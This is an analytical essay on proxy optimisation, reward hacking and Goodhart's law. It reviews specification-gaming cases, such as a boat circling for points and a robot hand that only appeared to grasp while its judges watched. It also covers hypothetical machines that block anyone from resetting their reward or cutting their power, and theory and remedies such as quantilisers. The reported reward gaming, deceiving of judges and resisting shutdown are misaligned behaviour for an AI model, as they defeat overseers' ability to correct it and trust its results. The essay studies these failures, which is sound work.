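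Wireheading could be dangerous if the machine's goal includes future reward. Instead of setting its reward to the maximum and then doing nothing, the machine would have a reason to stop anyone from resetting the number or cutting off its power.

### Variables left out of the objective

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave a more general reason to expect perverse results in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). He wrote that when a system optimises a function of several variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad.

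Whether this happens depends on how the variables are connected. Let x be something the objective includes and y something that people value but the objective omits:

- If x and y share a budget, so that x + y = 100, a system that maximises x sets x to 100 and y to zero.
- If x and y can each reach 100 independently, the system has no reason to change y in either direction.
- If every unit of x requires a unit of y, the system raises y to 100 along with x.

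So the danger Russell described arises when the omitted variable competes with the included ones for something both need, such as money, land or time. Researchers later proved a version of his claim for models with a shared budget. The printed faces are an example, because printing and hours of good life competed for the same 100 units.

Competition is common because most things people value use up energy, materials or somebody's attention. It becomes more common as a system grows more capable. For example, the farmland next to a warehouse is of little use to a machine that can only rearrange the warehouse, but it might become useful once the machine can build new ones.

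An obvious remedy is to give the system a moderate target instead of telling it to maximise. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* agrees that this seems to reduce the incentive for control, but argues that it can fail in an unpredictable world. Suppose an AI runs a factory and loses points according to the square of the gap between its output X and a target of 100. Its expected loss is

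(E[X] − 100)² + Var(X),

where E[X] is the average output and Var(X) is the variance, a measure of how much output fluctuates. If output averages 100 with a standard deviation of 5, the first term is zero and the loss is 25. The AI can reduce this only by making output steadier. It might build spare capacity, take control of its suppliers, or remove people who could get in its way.

The essay presents this as a route to taking over the world, but the AI can gain at most 25 points, so any appreciable downside to taking control could outweigh the gain. The example does show that a modest target for one quantity can imply an extreme target for another, in this case a variance of zero.

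### Would a clever machine know what people meant?

These scenarios can all seem absurd, because a machine able to rewire every human brain would surely know that nobody had asked for that. Hibbard raised a similar objection in 2006, and Richard Loosemore, of Wells College in New York State, made it more systematic in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014). He attacks both the molecular smileys and a scenario from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the new name of Yudkowsky's institute, in which a machine told to maximise happiness rewires people so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars.

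Loosemore argues that such a machine would contradict itself. It would know that its reasoning can go wrong, because its concepts fit the world imperfectly, its probabilities contain errors and it has to cut its searches short. Its programmers then tell it that the plan violates their intentions and must result from a design error. The scenario works only if the machine answers, in effect, "I don't care." Loosemore thinks this answer assumes that the machine's conclusions are beyond question, and he calls that assumption the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". He argues that a superintelligence could not coherently accept the doctrine while knowing that it is fallible, and he expects that it would notice the contradiction and redesign itself to be safer.

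Rob Bensinger had already replied to a shorter version of this argument in September 2013. He accepted that a superintelligence would understand what people wanted, perhaps better than they did. But he argued that this understanding would be part of its model of the world, while its choices would depend on its goals. On his account, programmers write the goals into a much simpler "seed" machine, which then improves itself until it is superintelligent. They cannot ask the superintelligence how to write the goals, because it does not exist yet. They also cannot just tell the seed to do what they mean, because it may not be able to work out what that instruction means. Once the machine understands the mistake, its goals give it no reason to correct it.

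Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) had defended a general version of this separation, the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that a mind could have almost any final goal, however intelligent it was. The thesis is about which minds are possible, not how often engineers would build a clever machine with a bad goal.

Bensinger has the stronger argument on the charge of contradiction. A machine can be wrong about the world, or its programmers can be wrong about what goal to give it. A machine that knows it is fallible has a reason to check whether the jars would really produce what its goal counts as happiness, but no reason to adopt a different goal unless its existing one refers to what the programmers intended. People are often in a similar position. Someone may know that a taste for sweetness evolved because it led our ancestors to calories, and still order a diet cola, which is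 sweet but has almost no calories.

Loosemore is more convincing about design. He proposes *checking code*, a separate part of the program that compares the machine's plans with what its programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had objected that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with its code might rewire their brains. Loosemore asks why a machine that must consult its programmers before acting would rewire them before consulting them. The question is fair, because Yudkowsky's objection treats approval as a score to maximise, whereas Loosemore's rule forbids certain actions until the programmers approve them. The rule would still need to specify who the programmers are and what counts as asking them honestly, and the machine would have to keep following it once it could rewrite its own code.

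Loosemore also doubts that a capable mind would have a single explicit goal. He contrasts logical systems that maximise a calculated utility with what he calls *swarm relaxation*, in which many small components adjust to one another until they satisfy many weak constraints. Motives in such a system would depend on a lot of context, and one badly written line would have less influence. His evidence is that about seven billion humans work this way and no logical system has reached human level. The comparison is a good reason not to treat explicit maximisers as the only possible design. It is weaker evidence that swarm relaxation systems would be safe, because humans have weak constraints and plenty of context and still sometimes do terrible things to one another.

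Bensinger's reply therefore depends on how a machine gets its goals. It assumes that programmers install the goals separately from the machine's knowledge, before it understands people well, and that the goals stay fixed as its knowledge grows. On those assumptions, learning more about human values wouldn't correct the machine's goals. If a machine instead learned about human values first, its designers might be able to direct it towards concepts it already had. This idea is behind later arguments that language models have made values easy to specify. The designers would still have to make the machine act on those concepts, because it could describe kindness accurately and still act unkindly.

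## 2016–2022: Proxy failures in small learning systems, and the first remedies

The earlier arguments were about hypothetical machines, but from 2016 researchers reported the same kind of failure in programs they had trained themselves. These were mostly in video games and robot simulations, where a bad result did no harm and anyone could watch a recording of it.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Dario Amodei and five co-authors, 2016) supplied some of the vocabulary for these failures. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) takes from it the term *negative side effect*, for the harm a system does when its designer leaves something important out of the reward. In *reward hacking*, a system scores highly on its reward in a way its designers did not intend. The 2017 paper's example is a vacuum cleaner that throws out the dust it has collected so that it can collect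 more.

### The boat, the brick and the hand

CoastRunners is a boat-racing video game. Most players try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The AI company OpenAI had put the game into an internal benchmark, assuming that a high score would mean a good race. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that an agent OpenAI trained on the score circled in a lagoon and knocked over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20% more than human players, even though its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way.

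OpenAI adds that no boat could score as much by completing the course in the normal way, so better training on the same score would not have made the boat race normally.

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) tried to train a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. An agent rewarded only for a finished stack made no progress, because random movements almost never produce one. The researchers therefore added smaller rewards for the steps along the way, which is called *reward shaping*. The arm received 0.125 for reaching the brick, 0.25 for lifting it at least 3 centimetres and 1 for stacking it.

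While Popov and colleagues were designing these rewards, the arm learned to flip the brick over. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) write in *Specification gaming* that the proxy was the height of the brick's bottom face, which rises when the brick is upside down. Popov and colleagues blame the flip on a grasping reward that used the wrong reference point on the brick. They give no score for the flip, but their final policies stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials.

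They also saw the arm avoid stacking, because it would stop earning the grasping reward before it began to earn the stacking reward. This may have been a different kind of failure from the flip, where the reward itself was wrong. Under the final rewards, holding the brick earned up to 0.5 per step as it approached the other brick, or at most 75 over a 150-step episode, while policies that stacked reliably earned more than 100. A perfect maximiser of those rewards would have stacked, so an arm that kept holding the brick would have been stuck on a mediocre policy.

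Programmers had written the rewards in both of these examples. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had people judge the behaviour instead. A person watches two clips, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A reward model learns to predict these choices, and the agent trains on the predicted reward while people go on judging new clips. If the model's rewards for the two clips add up to R₁ and R₂, it puts the chance that a person prefers the first at

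e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂),

so a lead of one point means a 73% chance. With about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips.

The method worked less well for a simulated hand meant to grasp an object. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same research, reports that the hand moved between the camera and the object and only appeared to be holding it. The true goal was a grasp, and the proxy was the approval of people watching a video. OpenAI shows the behaviour but gives no score for it.

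This is the early case closest to the smiling faces, because the hand produced the appearance of a grasp instead of a grasp. The people judging it knew what a grasp was, but they couldn't see the depth of the scene. OpenAI fixed the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene to make depth easier to judge. The hand need not have had any notion of deceiving anyone, because training reinforced whatever looked right on camera, including hovering in the right place.

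Christiano and colleagues found a different weakness in a test with the game Pong. They replaced the human judges with a program that always preferred the clip with the higher game score, and collected its judgements only at the start of training. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless volleys. The judgements were correct, but the reward model had been trained on too little of the game to predict later ones.

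The Pong result supports Hibbard's decision in 2004 to drop the hard-wired recogniser and let the machine keep learning from people. The hand result limits that support, because more people judging the same misleading video would only have confirmed the mistake.

### What a list of failures can show

By 2020, Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had gathered about 60 such cases from earlier lists and other researchers' contributions. They define *specification gaming* as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Its causes include badly shaped rewards, incomplete descriptions of the goal, misled human judges and faults in simulators. In one case, a simulated robot hooked its legs together and slid along the ground instead of walking as intended.

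The list is good evidence that these failures happen and that they come from more than one kind of mistake. It can't show how often they happen, because nobody knows how many trained systems it was drawn from. Sixty failures would be a rate of one in ten if they came from 600 systems, but one in 10,000 if they came from 600,000. The list probably favours funny or surprising failures, which makes loopholes look more ingenious than they usually are. It also leaves out every case that nobody noticed, so the true rate could be higher or lower than a reader would guess. Krakovna and colleagues may be right that the behaviour is common, but the list can't establish it.

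*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) provided a more controlled test with a set of small grid-based environments, some of which have both a visible reward and a hidden measure of what the designers wanted. Two standard learning algorithms became good at earning the visible reward but did poorly on the hidden measure. According to the paper, this was to be expected because neither algorithm had any mechanism for dealing with the problem.

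Krakovna and colleagues also argue that a very good algorithm may find a loophole that a poor one misses, so specifying the task correctly matters more as algorithms improve. Testing this requires training weaker and stronger agents on the same faulty reward and comparing them.

### Stronger agents on the same faulty reward

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, made that comparison in four simulated environments. In the first, the agent drives a few cars among simulated human drivers. In the second, it tightens or relaxes social-distancing rules during a COVID outbreak, in a population modelled on Austin, Texas. In the third, it plays the Atari game Riverraid, flying a plane along a river and shooting enemies. In the fourth, it gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes.

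They wrote nine faulty proxies for these environments. Some gave part of the true reward too little weight, some replaced it with a different measure, and one measured it in only part of the environment. They trained each agent on a proxy, then scored it on the true reward.

| Environment | True reward | Proxy | Did the true reward fall? | Was the change sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Short commutes, little acceleration | Acceleration penalised too little | No | No |
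| Traffic | Same | Lane changes penalised too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Same | Average speed in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Same | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Low economic, health and political costs | Health cost penalised too little | No | No |
| COVID | Same | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Points and smooth movement | Smooth movement given too little weight | No | No |
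| Riverraid | Points | Survival with little shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Low expected cost to the patient | Health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

"The Effects of Reward Misspecification" (2022) made agents more capable mainly by enlarging their neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the environment. In the five cases marked "yes", larger networks tended to earn more proxy reward and less true reward.

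They checked the result by varying factors other than network size. Finer control over the cars' acceleration left the proxy reward roughly unchanged but lowered the true reward. More COVID testing, which gave the agent a better picture of the outbreak, lowered the true reward slightly. In Riverraid, longer training on the proxy that undervalued smooth movement first raised both rewards and then lowered the true one, although larger networks had not lowered the true reward with that proxy.

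Four of the five declines included a sudden drop, which Pan and colleagues call a *phase transition*. The clearest is in the traffic environment where average speed replaced commute time. Smaller networks learned to merge a car from the slip road, which slightly slowed everyone else. Larger networks stopped the car on the slip road, so it never merged and traffic on the main road didn't have to slow down.

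A hypothetical example shows why this raises the reward. Suppose 20 cars, including the merging one, all travel at 20 metres per second. If the merging car stops and the other 19 speed up to 22, the average speed rises to 20.9, but the average commute gets worse because the stopped car isn't going anywhere.

The smaller networks could have stopped the car too, but only the larger ones learned to. Someone extrapolating from tests of the smaller networks would have missed this change, just as they would with the slowly improving printer of smiling faces.

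Pan and colleagues found that most of the proxies had a clearly positive correlation with the true reward. They measured it over 30 runs of each policy they examined, once very early in training and once when the proxy reward was highest. In these cases the correlation was lower at the second measurement but still high. Only the proxy that replaced commute time with speed had a negative correlation. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a later analysis of preference-trained systems, includes a two-outcome example of the same problem, in which training lowers the share of acceptable outputs even though the reward had looked predictive.

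Five failures in nine isn't an estimate of how often real rewards fail, because Pan and colleagues chose the proxies themselves. Some of the failures are also debatable. In the insulin case, the larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues price a hospital visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so one avoided visit pays for about 4,200 units. The treatment was worse only for a patient who cared about cost alone, and many patients would prefer it. The COVID case also depends on a value judgement, namely how much weight the political consequences of early restrictions deserve. The traffic cases don't have this problem, since hardly anyone wants a road system that strands a car to improve its average.

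Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies without access to the true reward. Their detectors compared an unknown policy's actions with those of a smaller policy that people had already checked, and gave higher scores for larger differences. They measured how often a detector scored a randomly chosen bad policy above a randomly chosen good one, where chance would give 50%. One detector achieved 88.9% on a traffic task but only 45.2% on the COVID task. Another achieved 88.1% on COVID and 57.1% on one of the traffic tasks. A developer wouldn't know in advance which one to trust. Training a policy to satisfy a detector would also turn the detector into another proxy. Pan and colleagues recognise this problem and call for detectors that can withstand such training.

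### Inverse reward design

As an early remedy, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017 that a robot treat the reward its designer wrote as evidence about the true goal, not as the goal itself. In their example, an engineer named Alice builds a robot to cross terrain of dirt and grass. She writes a reward for reaching a target quickly and keeping off the grass. The reward doesn't penalise lava, because her training maps contain none and she never thought of it.

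The robot then reasons as follows:

1. It works out how it would behave on the training maps if it maximised Alice's written reward.
2. It takes a range of possible true rewards and calculates how good that behaviour would be according to each.
3. It gives more probability to a possible true reward if the behaviour scores well on it, compared with the behaviour other written rewards would have produced.
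4. On a new map, it plans with all the rewards that remain plausible.

Step 3 assumes that Alice is more likely to write a reward the better it makes the robot behave on the training maps. If her true reward is w, the probability that she writes a given reward is proportional to exp(βV), where V is the expected value, measured by w, of the behaviour that reward produces in training, and β represents how good she is at designing rewards. The robot uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, to infer her true reward from the one she wrote.

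Suppose the robot initially assigns equal probability to crossing lava being worth −10, 0 or +10. The training maps have no lava to cross, so Alice's reward produces the same behaviour there in all three cases, and the three values stay equally likely. On a new map, a short route worth 10 points crosses one patch of lava, and a long route around it is worth 8. A robot that reads the reward literally counts lava as 0 and takes the short route. A robot that averages over the three values also takes it, because they average to 0. The robot takes the long route only if it plans for the worst case, in which the short route is worth 0 and the long one is still worth 8.

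Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combined the inference with planning for the worst case. They trained their robots on maps of 70% dirt and 30% grass and tested them on maps with 5% lava, where they entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. The method also helped when Alice had no sensor for lava and the robot received only raw measurements of the ground. Both kinds of robot did worse when she wrote the reward in terms of a classifier's labels. The classifier could mistake lava for the target, which led the literal robots astray. Robots using inverse reward design did worse because they reasoned about terrain the classifier had already sorted, which made it harder to judge how uncertain to be about the raw measurements.

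Another of their tests resembles the smiley problem. The robot has two sensors that agree on every training map, but on the test maps one sensor reads lava as the target and the other reads it as grass. A robot that relies only on the first sensor heads for the lava. Inverse reward design treats a reward based on either sensor as equally plausible, so the robot goes to the target that both sensors detect. The same reasoning would favour smiles on living faces in Yudkowsky's example, because they satisfy both of the rules that fit the labelled pictures.

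Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this caution also makes the robot avoid good things it hasn't seen before, such as a giant pot of gold. In the example above, an unfamiliar patch of gold would have the same three possible values as the lava, so the robot would go around that too. The researchers suggest asking the designer follow-up questions.

The method also needs the true reward, or something close to it, to be among the rewards the robot considers. Their version considers only weighted sums of measured features. If the features were the red, green and blue values of each patch of ground, probably no weighted sum would represent what Alice wants. The worst case can also depend on where the designer sets each feature's zero point, which is usually arbitrary, so the robot needs a standard of comparison. Using typical behaviour on the training maps as that standard worked best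 in their tests, although they expected the best choice to vary with the situation.

I think the most serious limit is the assumption that the reward leads to good behaviour in training, because some of the early failures violated it. The CoastRunners boat went wrong in the game it trained on. A robot that made this assumption, and correctly worked out that the score favoured circling in the lagoon, would conclude that its designers wanted it to circle. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states the condition that the designer must have approximately solved the problem of designing a reward for the training environment. The method can then help with surprises elsewhere. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) makes the designer's job easier by letting them write a separate reward for each of several environments, then combining these rewards as separate pieces of evidence.

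### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), instead proposed leaving the faulty objective alone and limiting how hard the system optimises it. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her design, the *quantiliser*, which she wrote up for a workshop in 2016. It starts with a probability distribution over actions that people trust, such as one based on how likely a person is to take each action. The quantiliser ranks these actions by the proxy, keeps the top fraction q and picks one at random, in proportion to its original probability.

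The design limits how much the expected cost can rise. Keeping only a fraction q of the trusted distribution multiplies the probability of any action by at most 1/q. Each action adds its probability times its cost to the expected cost, so if no cost is negative, the total also grows by a factor of at most 1/q. With q = 0.01, the expected cost is at most 100 times that of sampling from the trusted distribution.

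In the outcome pump example from the previous section, the firefighter had a 1 in 100 chance of carrying the mother out to 20 metres, and the gas main had a 1 in 100,000 chance of throwing her 60 metres. Suppose those chances are the trusted distribution, and nothing else gets her as far as 20 metres. A maximiser of distance always picks the explosion. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 keeps the explosion and almost all of the firefighter's 1 in 100 chance, so it picks the firefighter 999 times in 1,000 and the explosion once. The explosion is now 100 times as likely as before, the most the guarantee allows, but the rescue has gone from unlikely to nearly certain.

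The guarantee is only as good as the trusted distribution. *When to use quantilization* suggests that teachers may forget to penalise some failures, but are unlikely to forget the mistakes they often make themselves. Any dangerous failures they forget should therefore be rare in their own behaviour, and would stay fairly rare even if the quantiliser made them 100 times as likely. This is plausible if the distribution consists of real human actions, but a program that imitates people might get their rarest actions wrong, and the quantiliser could select those errors.

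MIRI notes that ordinary quantilisers do poorly in repeated games, where the guarantee for a single choice can become very weak. Suppose a disaster takes three steps, each of which a person would take 1 time in 100. A person choosing each step independently would cause it once in a million attempts. If each step also ranks in the top 1% by the proxy, a quantiliser choosing one step at a time with q = 0.01 causes it every time. Quantilisers also do poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

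A quantiliser might have done reasonably well at CoastRunners, since most people try to finish the race. If 1 in 1,000 human games consisted of circling in the lagoon, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 would circle in 1 game out of 10 and otherwise race like a very good human player. To do much better than that, it would need a smaller q. Finding a plan that people come up with once in a billion attempts would take a q of about one in a billion, and the guarantee would then allow a billion times the ordinary expected harm.

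## 2018–2026: The mathematics of optimising a proxy

A quantiliser limits optimisation by the same factor whatever is wrong with the proxy. To judge how far a particular proxy can safely be optimised, designers need to know how it differs from the true goal. Researchers began to study this mathematically in 2018, and their results range from a modest loss to unlimited harm. The outcome depends mostly on how often the proxy is badly wrong and on whether its worst errors occur where the true goal is also at its worst.

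### Four ways for a smile count to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. Their examples concern wind speeds, school tests and public policy, but all four mechanisms can also make a count of smiles fail as a proxy for human values.

*Regressional* failure happens because anyone who selects for a high proxy score also selects for error. Suppose a company counts smiles to find its happiest office. The winning office is probably happier than average, but its staff may also smile a lot out of habit, or the company may have counted on somebody's birthday. The office's real happiness is likely to be less exceptional than its score. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact measure.

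*Extremal* failure happens when a very high score comes from conditions nobody had observed when they chose the proxy. The assumed relationship between the proxy and the goal may only ever have been approximate. A straight line might describe smiles and happiness well for people who smile 10 to 50 times a day, but badly for somebody who smiles 5,000 times. Or the relationship may change completely beyond some point, as it would in a world full of printed smiling faces.

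*Causal* failure happens when intervening to raise the proxy breaks its link with the goal. If happiness makes people smile, wiring their faces into smiles raises the count without making them happier. This can happen even when the count is low, since one forced smile is no evidence of happiness. It can also happen when the person intervening understands the link. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that a builder who puts up many windmills can change the wind speeds that determined where to put them.

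*Adversarial* failure involves another agent with its own goals. If a government pays towns for every recorded smile, the towns have a reason to stage smiles. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a possibly untrue story about colonial India, where the authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money.

Several of these mechanisms can operate at once. The theorems that followed mostly concern regressional and extremal failure.

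### Normal errors and heavy-tailed errors

Regressional failure is the easiest to calculate. Suppose the true goal G and the error X are independent and each follows the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is their sum, M = G + X. Its variance is 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is √2, about 1.41.

One state in a million scores more than 4.75 standard deviations above the average, which here is a proxy score of about 6.7. The goal and the error vary equally, so on average each contributes half of any given score. A state with a proxy score of 6.7 therefore has an expected goal value of about 3.4, and error makes up the rest. Selecting just as strictly on the goal itself would give a goal value of about 4.75.

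That is a real loss, but only about one state in 2,600 reaches 3.4. Harder selection also keeps helping, because the expected goal remains half the score however high the score goes. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that in this case the correlation between proxy and goal among the top scorers falls to zero, but extremely slowly.

This changes if very large errors are more common. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. According to the blog post *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a normal variable that has exceeded 4 standard deviations has less than a 1% chance of exceeding 5. An error that is at least 1 and exceeds x with probability 1/x⁴ is heavy-tailed. If it has exceeded 4, it has a 41% chance of exceeding 5, and if it has exceeded 40, it has the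 same chance of exceeding 50.

Suppose the true goal is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the proxy is the goal plus an error of this kind. The table shows what happens as the minimum accepted proxy score rises.

| Lowest score accepted | States that pass | Expected goal among them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All | 0.50 |
| 2 | 53% | 0.94 |
| 3 | 3.7% | 0.84 |
| 10 | 1 in 7,900 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 1 in 98 million | 0.51 |

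At a threshold of 2, every state with a goal of 1 passes, but only one in 16 states with a goal of 0 does. At a threshold of 100, a state with a goal of 1 needs an error of at least 99, and a state with a goal of 0 needs an error of at least 100. These are almost equally likely, so passing is hardly any evidence about a state's goal.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove a similar result for a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 with a *power-law* error, whose tail shrinks like a power of x. As selection tightens, the expected goal first rises and then falls back to its starting value. During the fall, proxy and goal are negatively correlated among the states that pass. States with a lower goal value need a larger error to pass, and the larger the error needed, the further a power-law error exceeds it on average. In the example with a threshold of 10, the bad states that pass score 13.3 on average, and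 the good ones 13.0.

They also give a rough guide to when this begins. If ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal before any selection, choosing a smaller fraction of states than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. For a correlation of 0.9, that threshold is just under half of the states. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

This guide applies when the goal has an upper limit. If the goal and the error are both heavy-tailed, the result depends on which tail is heavier. When the goal's tail is heavier, the highest scores come mostly from excellent states, and the proxy works better the harder it is optimised. When the error's tail is heavier, selection eventually becomes harmful, but sometimes only when it is very strict. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, this happens only when selection is stricter than about the top one in 4 million.

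If the error is independent of the goal, selecting on the proxy can fail to improve the expected goal, but it can't make it worse than average. That can happen only if the error depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the goal has no lower limit. The error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the goal, but very large errors are more common where the goal is worse. As selection tightens, more and more of the states that pass are terrible ones with enormous errors, and the expected goal falls without limit. A smile counter would be like this if it were accurate among living people and made its largest overcounts in worlds with hardly any people left.

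El-Mhamdi and Hoang's simulation of a recommendation system shows how such a connection could arise. The user's taste drifts towards whatever the system has shown them, and the proxy underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 versions of the system, the proxy had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal. The version with the highest proxy score, 61,099, scored 986 on the true goal, where another version could have scored 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard this as compelling evidence about real systems, since the model is very simple and they chose its parameters.

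*Take Goodhart Seriously* uses these theorems to argue that harm is a plausible default for general-purpose AI and that optimisation should be limited. It reasons that designers can't write down the true goal, so they can't measure the tail of the error or find the breaking point in advance. But if designers can't measure the error's tail, they also don't know whether it is the heavier one. Their ignorance supports caution much more strongly than it supports the claim that harm is the usual result.

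A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic* objected to its assumption of independence. Smiles on human-looking faces usually indicate happy people, but they would not in a world where lifeless copies of people far outnumbered real ones, and the reviewer did not expect such errors to behave like random noise. The authors agreed that independence is a strong assumption. They had set out to model regressional failure, and thought extremal failure was probably more important.

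A counterexample in the same post shows that light tails are not enough without independence. The goal is standard normal, and the proxy's error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 when the goal is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Although the proxy is exact for states where the goal is high, a score of 20 is far more likely to come from an ordinary state with an error of about 19 than from a state whose goal is 20. As selection gets stronger, the expected goal ends up no higher than about 1. If the error had a standard deviation of 2 everywhere, the expected goal would grow without limit.

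### Things the proxy leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) proved a version of Russell's claim about variables left out of an objective. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophy paper, restates and criticises their result, which needs these conditions:

- The state of the world is a list of features, such as one person's well-being or the amount of beauty, and each feature has a lowest possible value.
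- True utility depends on every feature, but the proxy depends on only some of them.
- More of any feature raises true utility, and also raises the proxy if the proxy includes it.
- More of any feature uses up some of a limited budget.
- Utility, proxy and cost all vary continuously, without sudden jumps.

Under these conditions, a state that maximises the proxy has every omitted feature at its lowest possible value. If some omitted feature were above its minimum, the optimiser could reduce it slightly without affecting the proxy, then use the freed resources to increase a feature that the proxy includes. This would raise the proxy, so the original state can't have maximised it.

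For example, let a and b be two features with a + b at most 100, and let true utility be √a + √b, so that each extra unit of a feature adds less than the one before. Utility is highest, at about 14.1, when a and b are both 50. A system whose proxy counts only a sets a to 100 and b to 0, which gives a utility of 10.

Most of the loss in utility comes at the end. Moving the first ten units from b to a reduces utility by only 0.07, while moving the last ten reduces it by 2.6, even though the proxy rises by ten each time.

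Reducing the omitted features to their minimum isn't harmful if they hardly matter, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell added a condition called *Compactness*. It requires that, for any level of utility, the feasible states with at least that much utility form a closed and bounded set when the features' lower limits are ignored. Roughly, one feature can't be traded for another forever without utility dropping below the chosen level. Compactness guarantees that maximising the proxy can push utility down to any level, provided the lowest possible value of some omitted feature is low enough.

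Neth objects that this proviso weakens the result, because the lowest values may not be low enough to do harm. Suppose the world starts with a = 10 and b = 10 and most of the budget unspent, which gives a utility of 6.3. Maximising a still reduces b to zero, but utility rises to 10. The outcome is much worse than the system could have achieved, but still better than leaving it switched off.

His other objection is that Compactness excludes every utility function with a lower limit. Squashing a utility function into the range from 0 to 1 doesn't change the ranking of states, so the proxy would still lead the optimiser to the same bad state. But Compactness would no longer hold, so it can't explain the failure.

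Neth proposes replacing it with *Actual Balance*, the condition that some omitted feature is currently above its minimum and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present. In the example, no state with b at zero has a utility above 10, so Actual Balance holds if the world starts with a utility above 10 and fails if it starts at 6.3. Together with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first result, Actual Balance implies that maximising the proxy eventually leaves the world worse off than it is now.

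This repairs the argument, but Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion. Its advantage is that people can judge it case by case. Most would probably agree that a world with the most smiles possible and the least possible freedom, knowledge and health would be worse than the present one.

The assumption that every improvement makes something else worse is also open to doubt. A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* pointed out that it rules out changes that improve two things at once, which are common in reality. Treating toothache, for instance, gives people better health and more smiles. A smile maximiser might do a lot of good of this kind before it had to sacrifice anything. The theorem doesn't show how long that would last, because it describes only where optimisation ends up.

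Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that a designer can avoid the failure by repeatedly changing the proxy so that it always covers the features that currently matter most and least to true utility. Neth replies that this requires measuring every feature and its effect on true utility, and that someone who could do so would hardly need a proxy. He suggests stopping when things start getting worse, then looking for a better proxy. This requires knowing only whether things are improving or getting worse, though even that may be hard to tell if the harm is delayed or has several possible causes.

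### Hackable proxies and early stopping

A proxy is *unhackable* if no change of policy raises the expected proxy while lowering the expected true goal. Skalse and colleagues (2022) studied when a proxy can be unhackable. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* summarises their finding that, under certain conditions, leaving any term out of a reward makes it possible to increase the proxy while decreasing the true reward.

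A small example shows why so few proxies pass the test. A system can spend the day solving people's problems, telling jokes or doing nothing.

| Activity | Smile count | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Solving problems all day | 10 | 10 |
| Telling jokes all day | 9 | 6 |
| Doing nothing | 0 | 0 |

If the system must choose one activity for the whole day, the smile count is unhackable because it ranks the three activities correctly. But suppose the system can also divide its time. Solving problems for 80% of the day and resting for the other 20% scores 8 on both measures. Switching to a full day of jokes raises the smile count to 9 but lowers the true value to 6.

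To prevent every such switch, the count for jokes would have to be exactly 6. At 6.1 or 5.9, some mixture of the other two activities would still allow a bad switch. In general, if the system can choose any mixture of behaviours, a proxy is unhackable only if it is the true goal on a different scale, or if either the proxy or the true goal gives every behaviour the same score. Almost no proxy that designers would write in practice meets this condition.

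However, optimising a hackable proxy need not be harmful, because the definition requires only that a bad trade exists, not that optimisation leads to it. A system that fully maximised this smile count would spend all day solving problems, which is also the best policy for the true goal.

Karwowski and colleagues (2023) proposed *early stopping*, or ending the optimisation before the proxy reaches its maximum. Geometry shows how a stopping rule can work without anyone measuring the true goal. Suppose a full day of jokes scores 2 on the smile count and 1 on the true goal, while a full day of listening to people scores 1 on the smile count and 2 on the true goal. On a graph with the share of the day spent on jokes along one axis and the share spent listening along the other, the smile count rises fastest in one direction and the true goal in another, about 37 degrees away.

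The system starts idle and moves in the count's direction until its day is full, with two-thirds spent on jokes and one-third on listening. By then the true goal has risen from 0 to 1.33. The system can't go any further in that direction, but it can still raise the count by replacing listening with jokes. Its path now points 72 degrees away from the count's direction and 108 degrees away from the true goal's. Because the second angle is more than 90 degrees, the true goal falls, reaching 1 when the system only tells jokes.

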